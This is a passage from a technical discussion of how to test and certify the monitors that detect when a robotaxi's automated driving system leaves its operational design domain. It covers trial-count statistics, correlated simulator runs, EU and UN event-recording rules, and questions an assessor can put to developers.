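All three measures depend on knowing when the vehicle left its ODD. This is easy in a simulator, because the engineers set the rainfall and can read every internal value of the ADS. But simulated conditions can differ from real ones. If the simulated fog dims distant objects less than real fog does, the cameras will perform better in the test than on the road. The UN rules therefore require manufacturers to show that their virtual tests are credible.

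On a test track, engineers check the monitor against instruments, which also have errors. If the track's rain gauge is accurate to within 1 mm/h, for example, engineers cannot tell whether a reading between 9 and 11 mm/h means the rainfall was above or below the 10 mm/h limit. They can exclude such runs from the rates, but they should report how many they excluded, because these runs are among the hardest cases.

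Testers cannot control the conditions on a public road, so they have to determine them from several sources. A road operator's log shows when a lane closed, a roadside weather station gives the rainfall nearby, and reviewers can look for standing water in the recorded images. The reviewers should decide what the conditions were before they see the monitor's output.

An operator who reviews recordings only of unexpected stops will find hardly any missed exits, so reviewers also need recordings from drives in which nothing seemed to happen. If these were chosen purely at random, 10,000 checks would include only about ten exits, at the earlier rate of one in 1,000. It is more efficient to take extra samples from times when a nearby station recorded more than 8 mm/h of rain, and then correct the rates for the oversampling.

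### How many trials are enough

Suppose the monitor recognises every exit in a test. If its true missed-exit rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no miss in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a monitor misses 1% of exits, the probability that it misses none in 300 trials is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%. The probability is even lower for a monitor with a higher miss rate, so engineers say that a test with no misses supports a rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. This does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 1%, because that probability also depends on what they knew about the monitor before the test.

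If a monitor detects every exit from the operational design domain in *n* trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 3/*n*. A bound of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials, or more if the monitor misses any exits.

| Misses in the test | Trials for a 1% bound | Trials for a 0.1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 300 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 470 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | About 630 | About 6,300 |

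The engineers should choose a row before they start. If they plan for 300 trials, see a miss and keep adding trials until the figures look acceptable, the stated confidence is too high. A good monitor can also fail a short test. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the target, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a miss. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

A new version of the monitor needs new trials unless its developers can show that the change does not affect the results. Without this rule, they could fix each miss as it appeared and still count successes from earlier versions as evidence for the new one.

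#### One bound for all conditions can hide a weak one

The trials must also be representative, with different kinds of exit in the proportions that the vehicle will meet. The scenes in the test plan are good for finding errors, but they are not representative because engineers chose them to expose faults. The developers therefore need a separate sample to estimate a rate.

Even a representative sample may contain too few cases of a rare danger to show how reliably the monitor detects it. Suppose standing water causes 1% of the robotaxi's exits. A test with 3,000 exits then includes about 30 caused by standing water. If the monitor recognises all 3,000, the upper bound on its miss rate is 0.1% overall but nearly 10% for standing water. An assessor should ask for a bound for each condition, starting with the most harmful.

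The monitor's own contribution is even harder to establish. If the ADS misses 5% of exits by itself, the vehicle needs the monitor in 150 of the 3,000 trials. Even if the monitor detects all 150 exits, the result supports only a claim that it misses less than about 2% of such exits. This is still the figure to ask for, because failures shared by the ADS and the monitor can make the monitor much less useful in these cases than its overall score suggests.

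#### Why repeated runs are not independent

In a simulator with no randomness, running one foggy scene 300 times gives the same result each time, so the runs count as only one trial. Adding random sensor noise helps a little, but every run still has the same road, the same light and the same dark patch that the network may or may not recognise as water.

Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this. If each scene has *m* runs and the results of any two runs of the same scene have a correlation of *ρ*, then

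effective trials = total runs / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Suppose a test runs each of 30 scenes ten times, and the correlation between runs of the same scene is 0.7. The 300 runs are then equivalent to 300 / 7.3 ≈ 41 independent trials, so a test with no failures supports an upper bound on the failure rate of about 7%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent runs would support. If all the runs of a scene always agreed, there would be only 30 independent trials and the bound would be nearly 10%.

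Road data have the same problem. If 500 robotaxis meet one cloudburst, their logs contain 500 exits, but all the vehicles may well make the same mistake. It is therefore safer to count storms than vehicles, and a developer who claims thousands of exits should also state how many storms, fog banks and closures they came from.

### What vehicles record and manufacturers report

Testing can't establish how often a monitor misses an ODD exit in rare conditions, so much of the evidence has to come from vehicles in service. Annex II of the EU regulation lists 17 occurrences that an active ADS must record. They include the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre, a detected collision and a request to a remote operator, but not an exit from the ODD.

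| Case | Entries that the list would produce |
|---|---|
| The ADS recognises an exit and stops | Manoeuvre started; minimal risk condition reached |
| False exit followed by a stop | The same two entries |
| Missed exit, no harm | None |
| Missed exit followed by a detected collision | Collision |

Each entry includes the position, the software version and, where appropriate, the reason. The reason for a minimal risk manoeuvre would presumably come from the ADS, so it could be wrong. For example, if spray from a lorry makes the ADS stop the vehicle, the entry may well give heavy rain as the reason. The required time accuracy is one second, which is too coarse to check a half-second deadline for standing water.

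The UN rules also require a data storage system. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), an amendment to the global technical regulation proposed in May, sets the recording interval for images at 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after, presumably, the event that triggers the recording. These images should show a flooded lane just before a crash. If the rain had passed the limit ten minutes earlier and the monitor had missed it, they would not show the vehicle leaving its operational design domain.

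The experts who drafted the rules know that there are gaps. The UK's paper on stopping after an ODD exit, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, sets out three options for recording what happens after a feature without a fallback driver leaves its ODD. GlobalAutoRegs also notes that the draft guidance contains templates for in-service reports, with thresholds that define a critical occurrence. Such thresholds work well for collisions, but an ODD exit that the monitor misses might never reach one if it causes no harm.

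One remedy is to measure warning signs that come before a crash. In October the European Commission presented a study of such indicators, based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.832. These results are promising for traffic conflicts but provide little evidence about an ODD monitor. If a robotaxi were alone on a motorway in dense fog, both indicators would show no danger, even if the fog put the vehicle outside its ODD.

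The robotaxi's operator therefore needs its own log. Recording each condition every second, from both the ADS and the independent source, takes very little storage and would let engineers find missed exits later, when better weather data or the road operator's records become available.

### Questions for an assessor

The legal texts answer some of the questions that an assessor should ask, but they leave the manufacturer to answer several important ones.

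| Question | What the legal texts provide |
|---|---|
| Which conditions does the ODD leave out, and why? | The EU lists conditions to recognise; UN experts have put the description of the ODD on their list for further work |
| How soon must the ADS recognise an exit? | Point 3 of the EU's Annex II gives no deadline |
| How many independent exits support the missed-exit rate? | The EU asks for "reasonable coverage" of scenarios |
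| What do the ADS and the monitor share? | Annex II does not require an independent estimate |
| What did the vehicle log when nothing went wrong? | The EU's list has no entry for a missed exit |
| How did the engineers read the system belief? | The EU's hazard analysis must cover wrong comprehension of the surroundings, but Annex II does not require a record of it |
| How do mismatches in service change the specification? | The EU requires processes to manage safety over the vehicle's lifetime, without mentioning mismatches |

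The UN's second phase of work may provide some answers. A new expert group is due to first meet on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to propose amendments. Its topics include driving systems that consist of a single neural network. Japan has proposed that the group begin by identifying the issues, so specific requirements are probably some way off.

To check for shared causes of failure, the assessor should ask the developers for a list of what the ADS and the monitor have in common, and for the monitor's record on the exits that the ADS missed. If there were only five such exits, even a perfect record is weak evidence.

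Reviewing real cases is the best way to examine mismatches in service. Suppose the robotaxi's operator reviews 40 mismatches from one winter. In 25, the road-status message arrived late, and in ten, water on the lens cover made the camera's estimate unreliable. Repairing the data link and the cover would address those 35 without changing the ODD. In the other five, the ADS stopped near the same bridge because it had detected ice, which the monitor's formula does not include.

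The monitor would record those five stops as suspected false exits. An operator who wanted fewer needless stops might then make the ADS less sensitive, which would be the wrong repair. The developers should add ice to the specification, find a way to measure it and run new trials for it. Until then, they can take the bridge off the robotaxi's map of permitted roads whenever frost is likely.
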